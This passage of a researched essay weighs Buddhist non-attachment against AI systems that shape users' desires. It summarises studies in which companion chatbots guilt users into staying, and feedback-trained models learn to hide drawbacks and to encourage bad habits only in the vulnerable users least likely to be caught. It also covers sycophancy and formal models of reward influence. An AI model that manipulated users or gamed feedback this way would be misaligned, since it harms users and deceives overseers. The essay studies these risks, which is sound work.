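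This rule is sensible, but Anāthapiṇḍika's case shows a weakness in it. According to a commentary that Anālayo cites in a footnote, he avoided asking the Buddha questions for fear of tiring him. If so, he kept silent out of politeness rather than lack of interest. People also can't ask for something they have never heard of. Ruth's assistant could therefore mention once that some people find a wider practice of non-attachment helpful, and then leave it to her to raise the subject again.

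### The graduated talk

The Buddha had a standard talk for leading lay people towards renunciation. Translators call it the graduated or step-by-step talk. MN 56, in dhamma.gift's translation, describes him giving it to Upāli, a householder who supports the Jains and has come to defeat him in debate. Upāli loses and asks to become a follower. The Buddha tells him to investigate thoroughly first, and to consider continuing to give alms to the Jains, who have long relied on his family.

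The Buddha then speaks about giving, virtue and the heavens, followed by the dangers of sensual pleasure and the blessings of renunciation. He teaches the four noble truths only when he sees that Upāli's mind is "ready, receptive, free from hindrances". Upāli immediately attains stream-entry, then says that he has much to do and goes home.

*Step by Step to the Truth* explains the order of the topics. Most listeners regarded their craving for sensual pleasure as a dear friend, so the Buddha could not begin by blaming it for their suffering. He began with generosity and virtue, which they already knew could make them happy. He then described heaven, which showed that he was no prude. Next he argued that even heavenly pleasures run out, and that the gods who enjoy them grow careless and usually fall to a bad rebirth. After that, he presented renunciation as another way to be happy. The canon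 preserves the topics but not the full talk, perhaps because he adapted it to each audience, from a king to a poor leper.

The talk is meant to change what people want, and each step makes the next easier to accept, as in a good sales pitch. But unlike most salesmen, the Buddha told Upāli, who was ready to become his follower, to investigate first and to keep giving alms to the Jains. Upāli could also have stopped listening at any step.

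An assistant could copy the order of the Buddha's talk more easily than his judgement of who was ready for it. *The Dhamma in Brief* (2025), a class on the talk, suggests that he gave it to people whose minds he saw were ready for a deep insight. An assistant that can't see this would have to ask, and it might mistake a tired user's polite reply for readiness.

### How far lay people can go

Householders need not settle for budgeting. As Kelly notes, the Buddha tells a wanderer in MN 73 that many hundreds of his lay followers, men and women, have reached one of the first three stages of awakening. Those at the third stage are celibate and will never be reborn in this world, but people who still enjoy sensual pleasures can reach the first two.

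Scholars disagree about whether lay people could reach the fourth stage, that of the arahant. Some have read a list of accomplished householders as showing that they could. Anālayo replies that the list includes Anāthapiṇḍika, who can't have been an arahant because he was reborn in a heaven and arahants are not reborn. He quotes an older scholar's suggestion that someone who completes the training at home does become an arahant, but stops being a layman.

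Modern teachers have gone further towards granting Anāthapiṇḍika's request. In Burma, Ledi Sayadaw encouraged lay people to practise insight meditation around the start of the twentieth century, and from 1949 Mahasi Sayadaw taught it to many of them at a centre in Rangoon. S. N. Goenka, a businessman, spread ten-day courses from India to much of the world. Most of these teachers' students went back to their jobs afterwards, so non-attachment can still be a suitable goal for a householder. It matters more whether the person wants it, as the traveller to Rājagaha already wanted to arrive.

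### People who do not share the diagnosis

Colin isn't a Buddhist, and the Buddha's case against pleasure may not work for him. The graduated talk relies heavily on rebirth, because pleasure looks much worse if it leads to an endless cycle of loss and rebirth. If Colin expects to live only once, he can agree that every pleasure ends and conclude that he should enjoy it while it lasts.

He may also value things that involve clinging. Suppose his daughter wants to be the best young cellist in the country. A Buddhist could encourage her wholesome desire (chanda) to play well and hope that she loses the craving to beat everyone else. But the rivalry may motivate her to practise, and she may think that's worth a few miserable evenings after competitions. The Buddha's advice to Dīghajāṇu to work tirelessly doesn't settle whether she is wrong.

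Love is an even harder case for non-attachment. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements about the importance of things we don't control. On this view, her grief when her mother died was a recognition of how much her mother had mattered to her. Buddhists reply that non-attachment is not indifference, and that one can love someone fully without demanding that they last forever. This answers the objection that non-attachment means not caring. But if a father felt calm a day after his child's death, some people would admire him and many would think something had gone wrong. An assistant should not decide this question for Colin. If his mother dies and he asks for help sleeping, it should help with that without trying to make him miss her less.

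### Learning to want what one can get

A different objection applies even to people who say they are content. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which form when people's wants shrink, without their noticing, to fit what they can have. The fact that the fox doesn't want the grapes doesn't justify keeping them from him, because he stopped wanting them only when he couldn't get them.

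Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with "character planning", the deliberate shaping of one's own desires that Buddhists and Stoics recommend. This distinction is a good defence of Ruth, who chose her training and knows what it is for, but not of an assistant that secretly lowers Colin's wants. As with adaptive preferences, his desires would change without his knowledge, but here someone else would have planned the change.

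Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men there earned more, and only men could be promoted. Jayamma didn't waste energy being upset about this, because she saw no way to change it. We can't judge whether the pay was fair from her calm, even if that calm looks like equanimity. Nussbaum proposes asking what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. She points out that a person who fasts, unlike one who is starving, has chosen not to eat.

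The Buddha, in the traditional story, left a life of luxury, and Nanda gave up a comfortable home. Neither came to non-attachment by making the best of having nothing. A poor person can practise it too, but outsiders should be slower to recommend it to her, especially if they benefit from her wanting less.

### Does mindfulness pacify workers?

*Beyond McMindfulness* (2013), an essay by the management professor Ronald Purser and the Zen teacher David Loy, argues that corporate mindfulness courses treat stress as a problem inside the employee's head. Purser makes the same argument in his book *McMindfulness* (2019). For example, an overworked employee learns breathing exercises to cope with the workload, so the company doesn't have to hire more people to reduce it.

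Purser is a Buddhist, and he objects partly because companies have removed the ethics from a Buddhist practice. Other Buddhists are less worried. The Vietnamese Zen teacher Thich Nhat Hanh told the Guardian in 2014 that it doesn't matter if business leaders take up mindfulness for profit, provided they practise it properly, because it will change their outlook. This resembles Ānanda's willingness to let the nun begin from craving. But it is a prediction about business leaders, and it may take their employees a long time to find out whether it is true.

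A better reply is that the Buddha treated hardship as partly a material problem. In *Debt* (AN 6.45), he says that poverty, debt and interest payments are suffering for people who enjoy sensual pleasures. In DN 31 he tells employers to match work to people's abilities, provide wages and food, look after the sick and allow reasonable time off. In DN 5 he tells of a king whose adviser proposes to end banditry by giving farmers seed, traders capital and officials proper wages. These passages don't refute Purser's account of modern companies, and they give a Buddhist reasons to agree with him.

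Suppose Marta packs orders in a warehouse and takes home £1,600 a month. She tells her AI assistant that she is sick of always wanting things, such as a car, a holiday and the trainers her son's friends have, and asks it to help her want less.

The assistant could do as she asks by teaching her to watch a want rise and pass, and by unsubscribing her from shopping emails. If this worked, and meditation did not make her feel worse, as it does some people, she would probably be happier in a month, but she would still be paying £45 a month in credit card interest.

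The assistant could instead offer the same help but first ask her about the things she wants. Advertising may well have made her want the trainers, but she has a practical reason to want the car, because her late shift ends after the last bus and she walks home for an hour in the dark. The assistant might also ask whether she is paid for the 20 minutes she spends in the security queue each day, and offer to check her contract, find a debt adviser or explain how to contact a union.

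The second answer is better, and closer to the Buddha's advice to Dīghajāṇu, which tied happiness in this life to income as well as spending. It also has a risk, because Marta asked about wanting and may not welcome a conversation about unions. She may have good reasons to avoid a fight with her manager. The assistant should bring up her pay once, and drop the subject if she isn't interested.

A pay rise would not end her wanting either. According to a translator's note to AN 8.54 on Access to Insight, wealth often multiplies desires, so the exercises would still be useful if she won a rise. They might even help her win it, because someone who can go without a few things is less easily frightened by the threat of losing a shift.

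If the warehouse provides the assistant as a wellness benefit, the company gains when Marta stops minding her wages and has little reason to let the assistant mention the security queue. She should at least know who is paying for the advice before she lets it change what she wants.

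## Is shaping desires for a person's good less manipulative than shaping them for engagement?

Unlike Marta's employer, which would gain if she wanted less, most companies that influence people's desires through software gain when people want more. Many use engagement optimisation, which means training or tuning a system to increase clicks, time spent or return visits. A Buddhist designer might argue that if feeds and chatbots already shape desires for profit, shaping them for the user's own good can hardly be worse. Whether that is right depends on how engagement optimisation affects people's wants, and on whether a good purpose makes an influence less manipulative or only less harmful.

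### What ranking algorithms change

A feed can change how much people use it without changing what they want. If Colin watches for an extra half hour because the next video starts by itself, he is using the feed more, but that alone doesn't mean his desires have changed. They would have changed if, for example, he now looked forward to the videos while at work, or had come to care about something that didn't interest him before.

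The best evidence that feeds can change what people care about comes from politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to stay on either a chronological feed or the platform's algorithmic one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more engaged with X and 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The algorithm did not detectably change which party people supported.

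High engagement doesn't show that people are getting what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional and hostile tweets. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary users. Their comments suggested that platforms rely on engagement because it is profitable rather than because it reflects what users value.

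None of this work measured craving. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song came closer in 2022, when they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, use cruder tactics to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat with popular companion apps and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion tried to delay the exit, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving or offering to show a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment, and they became more inclined to give up the app. So the tactics increased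 use for a few minutes but probably reduced people's desire to use the app.

A longer experiment found something more like craving. Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, talked about themselves and seemed to take an interest in the user. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

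On a 100-point scale, people rated the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people who used the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future. Their mental health was no better. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and the warmer versions produced roughly one extra case of this for every 23 users.

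This resembles craving as the Buddha describes it, though in a mild form. The effects on sadness and on future intentions were about 6 points each, and in the largest group of participants (45%), liking and wanting the chatbot increased together.

### What models learn from approval

A model can learn such tactics from users' ratings without its developer planning them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. Some were wondering whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The researchers had those who went ahead enjoy it, which could lead them to rate the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

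The researchers admit that this set-up was unrealistic, but another of their results is more worrying. They trained a model on users who described their problems as if to a therapist, and made only 2% of them likely to reward it for encouraging bad habits. The model learned to recognise these users from what they said about themselves, and encouraged their bad habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem.

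Later work suggests the same. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences. On a simulated social network, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a related problem with real users' ratings of a public chatbot. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so training directly on their ratings risked making the chatbot sycophantic. Its developers now use these ratings only as an additional score when choosing between possible replies.

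Rewarding an assistant for reducing craving rather than increasing engagement would not remove the risk of manipulation. Suppose a developer rewarded Ruth's assistant whenever she reported a weaker craving. The assistant might learn to help her, or to make her too embarrassed to report a strong one. Williams and colleagues expect that any kind of feedback can be gamed at least somewhat.

### How far a chatbot can move people

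*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people held text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than even the expert humans.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions. Prompting models to supply facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Years of data on Colin might therefore add less to an assistant's influence over him than one would fear, at least in a single conversation.

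Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the effect on behaviour came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If this holds for smoking, a chatbot could more easily persuade someone to throw out their cigarettes if they already wanted to quit. But the finding may not apply to quitting itself, which takes months, while signing a petition takes a minute.

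A shopping experiment came closer to studying desire, and it also tested whether disclosure protects people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and warned people that the chatbot would promote some titles, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to be statistically significant.

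Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made it less persuasive, at 40.7%, but hardly anyone could identify what it was promoting. People in all groups were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar, so the persuaded readers seem to have wanted their books as much as the others did. After the researchers told them what had happened, about 5 percentage points fewer kept the book.

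### The Buddhist critique of the attention economy

Some Buddhists describe capturing attention as a way of producing craving. The philosopher Peter Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, argues that digital platforms shape people through "algorithmically reinforced craving" rather than coercion. Platforms learn what matters to people from what they pay attention to, then use this to choose what to show them next. They also speed up what Hershock calls desire turnover, in which people exchange one want for another. He worries most about freedom of attention, because someone who can't direct his attention can't freely form intentions, and his choices then become hard to tell from compulsion.

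The participants who wanted a chatbot more while enjoying it less fit Hershock's description well. The feed experiments did not measure desire turnover, so that part of his account is a plausible guess.

A Buddhist can also object to targeted advertising for reasons that have little to do with privacy. In 1929 Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, published an article called "Keep the Consumer Dissatisfied", arguing that satisfied people would not buy new things. A company that learned to target adverts without collecting anyone's data would respect people's privacy but could still keep them dissatisfied. Some adverts meet an existing need, as when someone searches for headache relief and finds a painkiller. Promoting new trainers to Marta's son every week is different, but it is often hard to separate the wants that advertisers meet from the wants they create.

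*Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes et al., 2025), a manifesto that Hershock co-wrote, extends the criticism to many opponents of addictive design. These opponents usually defend each person's right to direct their attention as they please. According to the manifesto, they thereby accept the platforms' own ideal, in which living well means easily getting what one wants, and object only that the platforms don't deliver it.

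One question in the manifesto is how technology could make people more aware of the moral outlook behind their use of it. Ruth's assistant could do this by asking what she hopes to find when she picks up her phone at midnight. But another question is how technology could help replace people's self-centred outlook with one devoted to relieving suffering. This would modify desires on a large scale, and whether it was manipulative would depend largely on the methods.

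### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert in that the person does not know what is influencing them and could not easily find out.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation starts from the ideals that, roughly, we should believe what is true, want what we have reason to want, and feel what suits the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Noggle judges the attempt by the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the person, so someone who sincerely tries to correct your outlook is not manipulating you, even if their view is mistaken.

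Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. This definition covers influences that are neither hidden nor misleading, such as a countdown clock that rushes someone into a purchase. Deciding how much engagement is sufficient takes a lot of judgement.

### Four ways to change a habit

Suppose Colin watches short videos in bed until one in the morning. The company that runs his feed could tune it to keep him watching, or secretly fill it with duller clips after midnight to reduce his interest. It could also add a coach that he hasn't asked for and label it as a tool for getting him to watch less. Ruth has the same habit and has asked for a coach.

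| | Hidden and exploits weaknesses? (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Makes the person fall short of ideals? (Noggle) | Engages reflection too little? (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive feed | Usually | Yes, unless its designers sincerely think he should watch more | Yes |
| Secretly cooled feed | Hidden, but the exploitation is debatable | Yes, if it misleads him | Yes |
| Labelled coach | Not if he can see its methods as well as its aim | Only if it misleads or shames him | Depends on how it talks to him |
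| Requested coach | Not if she knows its methods | Only if it misleads or shames her | Not if she considered its methods beforehand |

The addictive feed's influence can still count as hidden, even though everyone knows that companies want people to keep watching. Colin doesn't know that the company has learned he rarely stops after a video about football, or that it saves one for half past twelve.

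The cooled feed is harder to classify. It is hidden, and it relies on Colin not noticing the change. But it doesn't obviously exploit a weakness, because it is reasonable to lose interest in a dull video.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on political hostility in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 people and used a browser extension to rearrange what most of them saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Their algorithms favoured, for example, posts likely to appeal to both parties. Hostility towards the other party fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. Their well-being did not change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The participants didn't know which feed they had, but they had all agreed to take part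 in an experiment. Colin hasn't agreed to anything, and benefits this small would be a weak excuse for not asking him.

A label helps but doesn't guarantee that the coach is fair. More than half of the readers in the shopping experiment chose a sponsored book despite the label and the warning. Manipulation can also happen in the open. De Freitas and colleagues describe a farewell, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave", that is an open request and works through guilt. Colin's coach would do much the same if it kept telling him that his daughter deserved a less tired father. This counts against treating secrecy as essential to manipulation, and Noggle and Sunstein deal with the case better.

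Ruth's coach could manipulate her too, for example by inventing statistics. But she can agree in advance to methods that bypass her judgement while they work. A smoker who books a hypnotist knows that the session won't rely on argument, and the hypnotist doesn't manipulate her by doing what she came for.

### What a good purpose changes

Noggle offers the Buddhist designer his best defence. If the designer sincerely thinks that Colin's desire for videos is too strong, then weakening it brings Colin closer to what the designer sees as the ideal. An engineer who sincerely thought that people should have more fun could defend the addictive feed in the same way. So two companies could run identical programs, one sincerely and the other cynically, and only the cynical one would be manipulating its users.

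This isn't absurd, because intentions do matter to similar judgements. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. But someone who lies to spare a friend's feelings has still lied, because he meant to mislead her, whatever his reason. The designer of the cooled feed intends Colin to think that there is nothing good on tonight, and knows that there is. Even on Noggle's account, the designer is making Colin's beliefs worse to make his desires better. If Colin never formed a belief about the feed, Noggle might have to clear the designer of manipulation, but Sunstein would not, because Colin still had no chance to consider the change.

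A company that shapes people's desires for their own good manipulates them as much as one that does it for engagement, if it uses the same methods and is equally secretive. Its purpose still matters, because a feed that helps a user regain lost sleep does less harm than one that keeps them awake to increase engagement.

Purpose also affects whether manipulation can be justified. The wife in Dworkin's example may well be right to hide her sleeping pills, because her husband's life is at risk and she may not be able to protect him openly. The company can help Colin openly by telling him how late he has been watching and offering to stop the feed. Secretly reducing his interest is better than secretly increasing it, but still hard to justify.

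### Whether the person can change course

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, addresses the broader question of which changes in people's values are legitimate, not just which influences are manipulative. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, and *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She bases legitimacy on how a change comes about, so she does not have to decide whether to judge the result by the old values or the new ones, a central problem for formal models of preference change.

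Her provisional criterion is self-determination. It asks how far the person directs the change, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She imagines three people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he hears what his friend hears.
- Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz.
- Finley keeps watching jazz videos that a recommendation algorithm supplies.

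Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, while Ammann thinks Finley's is partly legitimate. Ruth's case resembles Daniel's. Colin, with his cooled feed, is worse off than Finley, because Finley at least knows he is watching a lot of jazz.

Changing course is often harder than it sounds. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used researcher-controlled accounts to test how users can get rid of unwanted videos on TikTok. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok buries this option in its interface. Stopping a change does not necessarily undo it, either. People who turned off X's algorithm kept following the political accounts it had led them to follow. Ruth's coach should tell her before she starts which effects she can reverse and which she can only stop.

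Some good changes to what people value, such as those that come with having a child, can't be stopped halfway. Ammann accepts that her criterion will rule out some changes that people would have welcomed, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she thinks the risks of dropping the criterion are worse. For a Buddhist designer who wants such a button, ruling it out is probably the most important drawback of her view.

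Ammann's other risk, that AI may block legitimate change, applies even to an assistant that never manipulates anyone. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that when people adopt a simple measure of what they value, they stop noticing what it leaves out. A student who concentrates on grades may lose sight of curiosity. An assistant that recommends hobbies to suit a man's existing tastes could keep him from discovering new ones. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models how a company could do this on purpose. A consumer learns her tastes from what she tries, and the company decides what to offer her. By offering only combinations that are unlikely to surprise her, it can keep selling while she learns nothing more about what she likes.

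A system for reducing craving could do similar damage. If its developer scored it by how few strong desires Colin had, it would tend to steer him away from anything exciting. If one of those late-night videos had been about building boats, the system might have kept him from watching it, and he might have missed out on spending the next ten years of weekends building one. In Payutto's terms, the system would have suppressed his chanda along with his craving.

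### No feed is neutral

The Buddhist designer still has a strong reply, which is that nobody can build a neutral feed. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit. Posts lower down the page got about 40% less engagement, although people rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. Some post has to come first, and even a chronological feed favours whoever posted most recently. A coach also has to mention one fact before another and adopt some tone. The designer can argue that if designers are bound to shape what people want, they may as well shape it for the better.

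The premise is right, and it undermines the excuse that an addictive feed only gives people what they choose. It also means that no coach can engage only Colin's reflection, so Sunstein's test has to be a matter of degree. But manipulation can be avoided even when influence can't. Teachers can't help influencing their pupils, but that doesn't entitle them to lie. A company must put its videos in some order, but it doesn't have to hide the reason for that order, look for the hour when Colin is weakest, or make the settings hard to find.

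Once a company has given up those methods, it still has many ways to rank posts, and it should choose among them with its users' good in mind. It could rank posts by what people say they want to see rather than what they click on. Milli and colleagues found that this would reduce angry and partisan tweets, although it might also show people more of what they already agree with.

The company could also stop the feed at midnight by default, with a notice giving the reason and a large button to continue. This would influence Colin, because people often keep defaults, but he would know about it and could override it with one tap. If he pressed the button every night for a week, the company should ask whether he wants to turn the default off.

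## Whose preferences should judge a change in preferences?

Suppose Colin leaves the midnight stop on, and by spring he has lost interest in late-night videos and is glad of it. In January he liked his evenings as they were and would have called this a loss. Under Ammann's criterion of self-determination, we don't have to choose between his January and spring preferences, because the criterion concerns how the change came about. A developer who trains an assistant by rewarding it does have to choose, because the reward has to reflect what someone wants at a particular time.

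### A model of someone who can change

Developers often describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, a model in which a system's actions lead from one state to another and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed function with a family of functions. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

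- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person, such as what is on the screen.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, θ, includes whatever affects how the person judges things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, when in cognitive state θ, would give to action a leading from state s to state s′.
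- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that an action leads to a particular new state of the world and a particular new cognitive state.

Because of T, the AI can move a person from one reward function to another. We can call each cognitive state a "self". Any self can score any step, so a craving Colin can disapprove of something the assistant would do to a calm Colin, even if the calm Colin would enjoy it.

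The developer has to decide whose scores to add up. With real-time reward, the self that exists at each step scores that step. With initial reward, the self at the start scores every step, and with final reward, the self at the end does. With privileged reward, the developer picks one self to score everything.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that considers each self separately instead of adding different selves' scores together. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is unambiguously desirable if every self that the person could become likes it at least as much as inaction. In symbols, EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every θ in Θ, where π is the policy, π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing, and EUθ is the total score that self θ would expect to give.

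### Ten steps of training

The numbers in this example are invented. At each of ten steps, an assistant either trains Colin to let an urge to watch videos pass or does nothing. He starts out craving videos. Training leaves him calm for the next step, while doing nothing lets the craving return. When he is craving, he finds training a nuisance and scores it at −3. When he is calm, he scores it at +2. He scores doing nothing at 0 in either state.

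If the assistant trains him at every step, the totals are:

- real-time reward: −3 + (9 × 2) = 15
- initial reward: 10 × −3 = −30
- final reward, or privileged reward with the calm self privileged: 10 × 2 = 20

Unambiguous desirability permits only inaction, because the craving Colin would rather have no training than even one session of it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Applied to Colin, they give these results:

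| Objective | Whose scores count | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | Trains him |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Trains him |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the AI | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, but the AI may not alter how his wants develop | Nothing |
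| Myopic reward | The current self, looking one step ahead | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | The self the developer picks | Trains him if the developer picks the calm self |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Nothing |

ParetoUD selects an unambiguously desirable policy that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another self.

The real-time result depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Training Colin gives a total reward of −1 over two steps, so the assistant leaves him alone, but +1 over three, so it trains him. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases with two selves, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will change the person if the changed self would give higher scores on average in the long run. Systems that plan over short periods are not safe either, since clickbait can raise reward in a single step.

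### Why no objective works everywhere

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either risk influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be practical. They show this with small counterexamples. In one, a person has two possible selves, and both would rather the AI left them alone. But the second self scores everything 20 points higher, so an AI maximising real-time reward turns the person into the second self and keeps them that way.

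A system trained on initial reward can still change people, even though initial reward seems to protect them from this because the system gains nothing from the changed person's approval. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though poetry would not make him happy. An AI that serves his initial ambition urges him to write, and he comes to hate being a poet. The AI keeps urging him to write because its reward still depends on his initial ambition.

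Final reward gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate, since the AI can change the preferences used to judge it. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is similar, because people rate an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

Real-time reward also assumes that the two selves' scores are on the same scale. If the craving Colin reported −30 instead of −3, constant training would total −12 and the assistant would stop. If the calm Colin then raised his score from 2 to 4, the total would be 6 and training would resume. Each self could keep exaggerating to outweigh the other. Unambiguous desirability avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each self prefers the policy to inaction.

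A Buddhist designer might give priority to the calm self's preferences, especially if the designer shares the low opinion of ordinary people's judgement expressed in the *Lotus Sūtra*. This would work if the calm self were the right one to choose, but Colin and the designer disagree about that.

### A coach and an addictive feed with the same numbers

Now suppose the action is autoplay instead of training. At first, Colin would rather go to bed, and he scores autoplay at −3. Autoplay leaves him hooked for the next step, when he scores it at +2. If it stops for a step, he goes back to wanting to go to bed. Constant autoplay totals 15 by real-time reward, −30 by initial reward and 20 by final reward, as training did, and nothing in the formal structure distinguishes the coach from the addictive feed.

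Carroll and colleagues compare two examples. Diana is on the couch, scrolling, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some, he will come to believe them and want more. The two cases are mathematically identical, so if the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no general formula can give the right answer in both.

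The model leaves out facts that distinguish the coach from the feed, such as whether Colin knows what the system is doing, whether he can stop it, and what happens to his sleep. A better model could include these facts, but somebody would first have to decide that they matter. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that developers could collect everything relevant in practice.

Another weakness of both examples is that they treat inaction as harmless. If the video company built the assistant, "doing nothing" might mean leaving the old feed running. That feed already influences Colin, so comparing the coach with it would differ from comparing the coach with no feed.

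### When the craving self agrees

Ruth asked for help, so her scores should differ from Colin's. In the middle of an urge she might score a training session at −3, because sitting still and watching the urge is unpleasant. But suppose that on reflection, while still craving, she scores it at +1. If this reflective score replaces the −3, constant training totals 10 by Ruth's scores when she is craving and 20 by her scores when she is calm. Both selves now prefer it to inaction, so it becomes permissible. The assistant would choose it under seven of the eight objectives. The exception is constrained real-time reward, which doesn't allow the assistant to change her wants even though she would welcome it.

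This matches the earlier conclusion that a person's own wish to be free of a craving can authorise help with it. The calm Ruth approved from the start, but the self who would have to go through the change also had to approve. Unambiguous desirability also allows others to help Ruth without declaring that her calm self is the real one.

But a favourable score does not establish consent. Colin might decide on reflection that he would be better off without the videos, and still tell the assistant not to interfere. The score also does not show what Ruth approves of, since she might enjoy the exercises, or dislike them but want the result. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can only indirectly represent preferences about being influenced.

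The change from −3 to +1 also assumes that Ruth's considered opinion should replace that of her craving self. If we counted the reflective Ruth as a third self instead, the irritated, craving Ruth would still score training at −3 and could still veto it. Giving priority to reflection is therefore a value judgement, though an easy one in Ruth's case, because she has said which opinion she wants the assistant to follow. Colin has not said this, so a designer who assigned him +1 because he would surely agree if he thought about it properly would be practising strong paternalism.

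It is hard to measure what people would want on reflection, even when they cooperate. One tradition in philosophy defines the ideal judge as fully informed, impartial and calm, but nobody is ever in that condition. Researchers have also shown that, without further assumptions, we can't infer from people's behaviour both what they want and how irrational they are. If Ruth buys cigarettes after a late shift, she may want them more than she admits, or she may be making a mistake by her own standards.

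Asking Ruth directly can shape her answer, so how the assistant asks matters too. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic inquiry, which it treats as the model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. An assistant could ask Ruth what she would miss about smoking as well as what she would gain by quitting. Her +1 would then be better evidence than a yes to "You do want to be healthy, don't you?"

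### Constructive Alignment

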